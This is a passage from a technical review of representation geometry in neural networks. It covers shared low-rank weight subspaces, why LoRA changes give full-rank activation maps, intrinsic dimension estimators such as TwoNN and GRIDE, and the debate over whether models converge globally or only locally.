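The activation measurements don't clearly support the idea of a special low-rank subspace either. Roger and colleagues measured effective rank, or how evenly variance is spread over the principal components. On time series, the pretrained model's average effective rank fell from about 50 to 27 during training, while the randomly initialized model's fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps. Because the randomly initialized model reached a lower effective rank, low effective rank alone can't explain the pretrained model's advantage.

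They also fitted a linear projection that turns the language model's activations on ordinary text into a curve, with one number per token. They trained it to make the curves resemble real time series, without pairing specific texts with specific series. On new text, the average squared error between a curve and the nearest of 10,000 real series was 0.72. Both have a variance of 1, so this corresponds to a correlation of 0.64, which is modest for the best of 10,000 candidates. But the pretrained model's curves matched 686 different series, compared with 54 for a model with random weights.

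A network can transfer well without preserving much of its pretrained subspace. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) fully fine-tuned a network pretrained on optical satellite images to work with satellite radar data. The fine-tuned network performed as well as one pretrained on radar. But a score for how well 32 directions survived, where 1 means full preservation, fell to about 0.10 in the early and middle layers and about 0.5 in the last layers.

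### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their starting weights, task or data. The largest collections they studied were 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 Llama-3 8B models. They also studied smaller collections of image classifiers and of image and 3D-shape generators.

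They extracted a subspace for each layer as follows:

1. Stack the matching weight matrices from all the models and subtract a mean.
2. Treat the columns of all the matrices as data points and find their principal directions. In some analyses, do the same for the rows.
3. Keep the leading directions, up to a chosen number or share of the variance.
4. Project each model's weights onto these directions and add the mean back.

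Much of the models' accuracy survived the projection. "Left out" means that the model being tested did not help to determine the subspace.

| Models | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in the collection, 16 directions | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Vision transformers left out, 16 directions | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Five ResNet-50 classifiers, some fine-tuned | 90.9% | 87.6% |
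| ResNet-50s trained from scratch, left out, 60% of variance | 81.0% | 56.7% |
| The same, 80% of variance | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| The same, 95% of variance | 81.0% | 80.9% |

The averages hide some larger losses. Among the five ResNet-50s, accuracy on a collection of pet photographs fell from 93.5% to 83.8%.

The directions were also useful for new tasks. When Kaushik and colleagues trained only about 10,000 coefficients of a vision transformer, the model reached 91% to 98% of the accuracy of full training on five image datasets. Their method resembles Li and colleagues' but uses learned directions instead of random ones.

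### How much comes from shared starting weights

Shared starting weights could explain much of the result for transformers. The Mistral adapters all modify one model, and the Llama models are also fine-tuned. Kaushik and colleagues describe the vision transformers as having varied initializations, but they took these models unfiltered from a public repository, where fine-tuned copies of a few popular models are common.

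When the method decomposes both rows and columns, it subtracts the average weight matrix. For fine-tuned copies of one model, this average is close to the original weights, so adding it back restores most of each model, and the subspace only has to capture what fine-tuning changed. A useful control would be to measure the accuracy of the average weights without the subspace.

Kaushik and colleagues' theory also applies most clearly to this case. To link functions to weights, it assumes that all the models start from the same weights and change only slightly. They say the theory shows when a shared subspace can be estimated, but does not show that a low-dimensional one exists.

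The extraction method requires weights that are already aligned. Fine-tuned copies of a model usually meet this requirement, but separately trained transformers don't, because their units have no common order. Two such networks could compute the same function and still have weights that look unrelated, as with the reordered channels in the stitching experiments.

The ResNet-50s trained from scratch avoid this objection, but they support a much narrower claim. For these networks, the method treats each spatial filter as a data point. A 3 × 3 filter has nine numbers, so the shared subspace cannot exceed nine dimensions. In 36 of ResNet-50's convolutional layers, the filters are 1 × 1, so each is a single number and projecting it onto one direction loses nothing. Reordering the channels changes only the order of the filters, so it doesn't affect the subspace. The result shows that the networks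 use similar spatial patterns, but not that they combine their channels in similar ways, because every filter keeps its own coefficients.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested 20 non-convolutional generators of 3D shapes, all trained from scratch. Keeping 95% of the variance raised the average distance between generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087. This is some evidence from outside convolutional networks, but keeping 95% of the variance may still require many directions.

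Shared initialization is another possible explanation for the LoRA result. Most of the variance in the 500 Mistral adapters lay in 16 or fewer directions, and each adapter had rank 16. If every adapter's A matrix started from the same random numbers and changed little, the A matrices would share about 16 directions regardless of the tasks. This wouldn't explain shared directions in B, which starts at zero. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of analyzing A and B separately, which is that many different pairs give the same product BA. Analyzing the product would avoid this ambiguity.

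Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can change its weights in unrelated directions if the training objectives differ. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the same data with six objectives. Three of them gave almost the same weight change, with cosines of at least 0.97. A fourth, DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, changed the weights in an orthogonal subspace and gave the highest accuracy on math problems.

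### Why a low-rank change gives a full-rank map

Suppose a linear layer turns an input x into activations h = Wx, where W is an invertible n × n matrix and x and h are columns. LoRA changes W to W + BA, with BA of rank r. For the same input, the new activations are

h′ = (W + BA)x = h + BAW⁻¹h = (I + BAW⁻¹)h.

The map from old to new activations is therefore M = I + BAW⁻¹. The difference h′ − h lies in a subspace of at most r dimensions, but M normally has rank n. M leaves h unchanged whenever AW⁻¹h = 0, which holds throughout a subspace of at least n − r dimensions. With n = 4,096 and r = 16, that is at least 4,080 dimensions. The old and new layers therefore share nearly everything, not just a small subspace.

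More generally, let W′ be any new weight matrix, so that M = W′W⁻¹. Because W is invertible, M has the same rank as W′, and M − I has the same rank as the weight change W′ − W. Every h equals Mh − (M − I)h, so the outputs of M and M − I must together span all n dimensions:

rank(M) + rank(W′ − W) ≥ n.

For a wide layer, the map and the weight change therefore cannot both have low rank. The number of parameters needed to specify the change is a third quantity, as these examples with n = 4,096 show:

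| Change to W | Rank of the change | Rank of the map | Numbers that specify the new weights, given W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rank-16 product BA | 16 | at least 4,080 | 131,072 |
| Double every weight | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |
| Replace W with a rank-50 product | at least 4,046 | 50 | 409,600 |

The last row also shows that a low-rank map between activations does not imply a low-rank change in the weights. In that row, a rank-50 map predicts the new activations perfectly, but the difference between the old and new layers' weights has almost full rank.

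These formulas are exact only for a single layer with unchanged inputs. If LoRA also modifies earlier layers, x changes, and nonlinear steps can spread a low-rank difference over many more directions. If W isn't invertible, the new activations may depend on parts of x that W discards, so there may be no exact linear map from the old activations to the new ones.

A rank sweep from a model to its lightly fine-tuned copy would mostly reflect the copy's variance spectrum, as in the rotation example, so the rank at which the sweep saturates would be unrelated to the rank of the LoRA adapter.

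### Evidence that would link the two findings

An experiment connecting low-rank fine-tuning with low-rank maps would have to follow the same directions in both. The columns of B are a natural choice because they are the directions in activation space along which an adapter changes a layer's output. A researcher could train adapters for the same tasks in two separately trained models, then use a map fitted on general text to carry one model's adapter directions into the other. If the two findings have a common cause, the mapped directions should match the other model's adapter directions much better than random directions with the same variance do.

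A more direct test would compare two adapters, one that can change only the directions that the map carries to the other model and one that can change only the directions it does not. Both sets would have the same number of directions and the same variance. If fine-tuning works because it reuses a small shared subspace, the second adapter should do much worse. If both work equally well, the low rank of fine-tuning has little to do with what the models share.

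The closest existing method is *Cross-LoRA* (2025), which moves adapters between different language models without training data. It aligns subspaces of the two models with a truncated singular value decomposition and projects the adapter from one to the other. On reasoning benchmarks, the transferred adapters outperformed the base models and matched adapters trained directly on the target model.

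This suggests that the directions an adapter uses can have working counterparts in another model. But as with steering vectors, transferring a few directions doesn't set an upper limit on how many the models share. A stronger test would vary the number of directions the alignment keeps and use randomly generated adapters as a control. If real adapters still worked at ranks too low to preserve most other shared directions, that would suggest fine-tuning favors a small shared subspace.

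## Intrinsic dimension of representation spaces

The intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations is the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. Estimates for language models are usually in the tens, for layers with hundreds or thousands of units. These estimates don't limit the rank of a map between two networks, because a set of points with few local coordinates can curve through many linear directions. The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning is a different quantity, which counts adjustable numbers in training.

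### Linear and local measures

Linear measures of dimension depend only on the variance spectrum. One is the number of principal components needed to account for a set share of the variance, such as 99%. Another is the participation ratio, the square of the variances' sum divided by the sum of their squares. With n components, it ranges from 1, when one component holds all the variance, to n, when all the variances are equal.

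Nearest-neighbor estimators instead use the distances between nearby points, so they count a curved line as one-dimensional however much it bends. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), a review for neuroscientists, distinguishes this intrinsic dimensionality from embedding dimensionality, the number of linear directions the activity occupies.

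In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) computed both intrinsic dimension and linear measures of dimension, and expected the linear measures to be at least as large. This is true of the number of independent directions that the points span, but the participation ratio can be smaller than the intrinsic dimension. For example, points on a flat sheet with variances of 100 and 1 along its two axes have an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a participation ratio of 1.02.

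### Estimating dimension from two neighbors

TwoNN, a widely used estimator, needs only each point's two nearest neighbors. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. For each of N points, measure the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbor and r₂ to its second nearest, and compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest, and give the j-th one the value F = j/N.
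3. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, leaving out the last point, where 1 − F is zero.
4. Fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

The method assumes that the points are evenly spread within each small neighborhood. The nearest neighbor is then equally likely to be anywhere in the d-dimensional ball that extends to the second nearest. A ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the chance that the nearest neighbor is within r₂/μ is μ^(−d). This is also the share of points whose ratio exceeds μ, so 1 − F = μ^(−d). Taking logarithms gives −log(1 − F) = d log μ, a line with slope d.

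The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. In high dimensions, a tiny error in the distances therefore causes a large error in the estimate of d.

GRIDE, a generalization of TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its k-th and 2k-th nearest neighbors. A larger k makes the estimate less sensitive to noise but more sensitive to curvature. Researchers usually try several values and look for a range where the estimate is stable.

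### A one-dimensional set that needs a rank-100 map

Suppose every input to a network is an angle θ, with all angles equally likely, and the network has two units with activations cos θ and sin θ. The activations form a circle. One number, θ, specifies a point on it, but the circle spans a two-dimensional space, so a linear map that reproduces it must have rank 2.

A second network encodes the angle as in the earlier example, with 100 units from cos θ and sin θ up to cos 50θ and sin 50θ. The activations form a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1, but the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio is 100. If a third network's activations are a rotation of the second's, the best linear map between them has rank 100, and a rank-1 map explains only 1% of the variance.

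The best linear map from the second network to the circle has rank 2 and an R squared of 1. Although both networks contain exactly the same information about the input, the best linear map in the opposite direction explains only 2% of the variance, because it can reproduce cos θ and sin θ but none of the other 98 units.

Estimating the dimension of the winding curve also requires a dense sample, because the curve is about 1,300 units long but stays only about 7 units from the center. With 10,000 points, a point's nearest neighbors in the sample are also close to it along the curve, but with a few dozen, the nearest neighbor is often far away along the curve, which makes the estimate too high.

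### Models agree best where their dimension is highest

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) compared the intrinsic dimension of five language models layer by layer: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, each with 32 layers of width 4,096. The inputs were 20-word sequences from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They recorded the activations at the last token of each sequence and applied GRIDE to samples of 10,000.

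The estimates were in the tens throughout. In four of the models, they rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, at about layers 17 to 23. When the words were in random order, the estimates stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the peak grew during training.

Cheng and colleagues compared models using a score called information imbalance. They took each sequence's nearest neighbor in model A and found that neighbor's rank by distance in model B. For N sequences, the score is 2/N times the average rank, so it is near 0 if A's nearest neighbors are also close in B and near 1 if the models are unrelated. Scores were lowest where the two models' peaks in intrinsic dimension coincided. Neighbors in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest intrinsic dimensions, predicted neighbors in the other models better than the reverse.

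This complicates the idea that networks share a low-dimensional core and differ in everything else, which might lead us to expect the best agreement in the layers with the lowest dimension. But the high-dimensional layers are also far from the input and output, where activations depend more on individual words. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks also agreed well, so a high dimension isn't necessary for agreement.

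The result doesn't establish the rank of a linear map either, because information imbalance is computed from neighbor ranks and involves no such map. Information imbalance can also be low when the two models' neighborhoods agree only loosely. Cheng and colleagues treated scores up to 0.1 as low, but with 10,000 sequences, a score of 0.1 means that a sequence's nearest neighbor in one model ranks 500th on average among its neighbors in the other.

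Even the peak intrinsic dimensions are low compared with the layer widths. Other studies, including *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), report estimates of similar size.

| Study | Layer width | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, five models | 4,096 | in the tens |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds*, six models | 768 to 2,048 | 19 to 22 at the peak |
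| *Geometry of Decision Making*, several models | 768 to 4,096 | 5 to 38 |

The peak intrinsic dimension of 19 to 22 is 1% to 3% of the width, the same share that Paris and Finn reported for the saturation rank of maps from language models to the brain. The match is probably a coincidence, because their figure counts the linear directions that noisy recordings could support, whereas intrinsic dimension counts local coordinates.

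The layers of a model that best predict brain activity also tend to have high intrinsic dimension. Cheng and Antonello tested this with brain recordings from three people, each listening to 20 hours of stories. In four models, the average correlation across layers between intrinsic dimension and prediction accuracy was 0.85 to 0.96. When they measured dimension by the participation ratio, the correlations were similar in three OPT models but −0.05 in Pythia-6.9B. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) predicted brain activity from captions and found that accuracy instead peaked after the high-dimensional phase.

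### Doubts about the estimates

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the peak using TwoNN in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including three that the 2024 study had not covered. They also estimated a higher intrinsic dimension for sentences with nested clauses than for similar sentences whose clauses were joined by "and".

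It is much less certain whether the peak reflects intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that nearly all network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can't raise the dimension of a set, so a rise in the estimate from one layer to the next can't be a rise in true intrinsic dimension. In language models, the true dimension is zero in every layer, because texts consist of discrete tokens and so produce only separate points.

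An estimate of intrinsic dimension can rise while the true dimension stays the same. Suppose 1,000 points are drawn at random from a two-dimensional strip that is 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide. TwoNN gives an estimate of about 1, because neighboring points are much farther apart along the strip than across it. If a layer stretches the width to 1 unit, the estimate rises to about 2.

Schulte and Rügamer found that intrinsic dimension estimates in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models closely followed an entropy measure of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. If the estimates reflect this spread, Cheng and colleagues' models agree best at the layers where variance is spread over the most linear directions. A rank sweep between those layers should then level off at a higher rank than one between other layers, simply because the variance is more spread out. This may hold only for last-token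 activations. When Gabriel and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens, two components held nearly all the variance in the middle layers of four transformers.

The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of texts. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) gave language models 10,000 passages, each ending in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Passages ending in the same noun formed clusters. With 25 nouns, each cluster had 400 passages, so a point's 128 nearest neighbors were nearly all from its own cluster, and GRIDE's estimate reflected how one word's representation varies with context. With 1,000 nouns, each cluster had only 10 passages, and the estimate reflected how the nouns were arranged relative to one another.

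The switch begins when the number of neighbors equals the number of passages per noun. With fewer neighbors, adding nouns lowered the estimate, and with more, it raised it. This can reverse a comparison between word types. Nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but a lower one when Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type, with 400 passages per word. Cheng and colleagues ended each sequence at its twentieth word, whatever that word was, so their estimates probably mix the two situations, with common words in large clusters and rare ones alone.

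*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) tests whether a component count stays the same when one rewrites a network in different coordinates without changing its outputs. The count describes the model itself only if it stays the same. Suppose we stretch one direction of a layer's activations tenfold and shrink the weights applied to it by the same factor. This changes the participation ratio and may change the nearest neighbors, but it doesn't change the true intrinsic dimension or the rank of the best unrestricted linear map to another network.

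### Small subspaces for single properties

A single linguistic property often takes up only a few linear directions. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, studied two older language models, ELMo (width 1,024) and BERT (width 768). They projected each word's activations onto d directions and used a small neural network to predict the property from the result, training the projection and the network together. They then looked for the smallest d that gave an accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best.

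Identifying a word's part of speech, out of 45 options, took 4 to 10 dimensions, depending on the model and layer. Naming the grammatical relation between two words took 3 to 6, and finding the word that another word depends on took 11 to 21. These numbers are small partly because the network that takes the projection as input is nonlinear and can separate many classes in a few dimensions, much as a stitch can place ten classes along a line. Linear probes did slightly worse.

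For comparison, Hernandez and Andreas gave each word an arbitrary tag and trained probes to predict the tags, which took 128 or 256 dimensions in most layers. The tags depend only on which word it is, so word identity is spread over many more directions than grammar is. Two language models that read the same text both receive the identity of each word, and a map between them that kept only the grammatical directions would lose much of this information.

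Many small subspaces can add up to a large one. For two subspaces U and V, the combined dimension is

dim(U + V) = dim U + dim V − dim(U ∩ V).

If a model encodes 100 properties in five dimensions each, together they can take up anywhere from five dimensions, if they all share the same subspace, to 500, if no subspace overlaps with the span of the others. Hernandez and Andreas found some overlap. In several layers, a smaller subspace inside the part-of-speech subspace was enough to tell the kinds of verb apart. But they studied only three grammatical tasks, which is too few to estimate the total for everything a model encodes.

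As with maps fitted to separate kinds of input, each of the 100 properties could transfer between networks through its own rank-5 map, while a single map for all of them might need rank 500.

### The dimension of a collection of representations

Antonello, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*, measured how well features that predict one representation also predict others, which is different from intrinsic dimension despite the similar wording. They compared 100 representations, including word embeddings, layers of language and translation models, and grammatical labels. For each one, they compressed ordinary word embeddings to the 20 numbers that best predicted it, then tested how well those numbers predicted each of the others.

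The result was a 100-by-100 table. Two factors explained 22% and 10% of its variance, far more than any other factor. The main factor ran roughly from representations of the current word to representations of the next word.

Each representation is a single point in this analysis, so the two factors describe how representations differ, not how many directions each one uses. Similarly, a flat chart that places 100 libraries by how similar their collections are would not show how many subjects each library covers. The two factors also leave 68% of the variance unexplained, so even the set of representations is only loosely two-dimensional.

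### Do networks converge globally or locally?

Researchers also disagree about whether networks are converging on a common overall geometry or only on which inputs are close together. Gröger and colleagues argue for the second view. They compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images and corrected each similarity score for chance. The correction shuffles the captions many times, takes a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ, and rescales the real score s to

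(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s is below τ. They recorded the best score over all pairs of layers and applied the same rule to the shuffled data.

The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between performance and the overlap in the two models' lists of nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after correction. As language performance improved, the two models' representations therefore became more similar in which inputs are neighbors, but not in how far apart they are.

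Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself could have removed the CKA trend. With m inputs, the average CKA after shuffling is

√(PR_A · PR_B) / (m − 1),

where PR_A and PR_B are the participation ratios of the two layers. For 1,024 inputs and participation ratios of 100, it is about 0.1. When researchers take the best score over all layers, the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the largest participation ratios, which may not be the layers that agree best. If larger models have some layers with very large participation ratios, the threshold can rise faster than the similarity.

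In the LLaMA family, the correction changed the CKA trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle and at the end of the language models, the correction did not change the trend's sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The evidence for local agreement is also limited, because it depends on how many inputs are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) increased the number of image–text pairs from 1,024 to a million and found that the overlap between models' lists of ten nearest neighbors fell sharply. The overlap was much more stable when the lists grew in proportion to the data. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to the ten nearest of a million inputs being much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. Models may therefore agree on broad neighborhoods but disagree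 on fine distinctions within them.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues propose an explanation for why agreement peaks in the middle layers in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (2026). They assume that languages have a hierarchical structure and share its abstract levels but not surface levels such as vocabulary. The best possible next-token predictor first infers the abstract levels from the words, then works back down the hierarchy to predict the next word. If successive layers carry out these steps, the middle layers hold the most shared information. Transformers trained on artificial languages of this kind behaved much as predicted, even when separate networks learned the two languages.

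They measured similarity with neighbor-based scores, partly because of Gröger and colleagues' results, so their choice isn't independent evidence that convergence is local. They also distinguished similarity (having the same neighbors) from alignment (encoding shared information along the same directions). Within a single model trained on two languages, alignment appeared only when the training data had enough sentences that mixed the languages, while similarity didn't depend on those sentences.

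### What a single linear map can miss

A rank sweep assumes that one linear map can describe the relation between two networks for every input. That assumption fails for the circle and the winding curve. With 10,000 random angles, every point has the same ten nearest neighbors in both networks, so the neighbor overlap is perfect. But their CKA is 0.14, and the best linear map from the circle to the winding curve explains 2% of the variance at rank 2. A researcher who ran only the rank sweep would find a tiny shared subspace, even though the two networks contain the same information.

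However, a linear map can succeed even when CKA is low. Suppose two networks encode the same 100 uncorrelated features, and every feature has a variance of 1 in both networks, except for one that has a variance of 10,000 in the second. Their CKA is about 0.1, but a linear map of rank 100 predicts either network's activations perfectly from the other's, because it can rescale each direction separately. Gröger and colleagues' results are therefore not direct evidence against linear maps. They also concern vision and language models, whereas many of the successful linear maps connect two language models.

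Testing a nonlinear predictor on held-out inputs would show how much a sweep leaves out. If the predictor explains much more of the target's variance than the best unrestricted linear map, the saturation rank describes only the linear part of what the networks share.

Fitting separate maps to small groups of similar inputs would test for curvature. A rank-1 map is nearly perfect on a short enough stretch of the winding curve, although the whole curve needs rank 100. If the local maps between two real networks had much lower ranks than the global one, the networks would share a set of points that can be described locally with few coordinates, but not a low-dimensional linear subspace.
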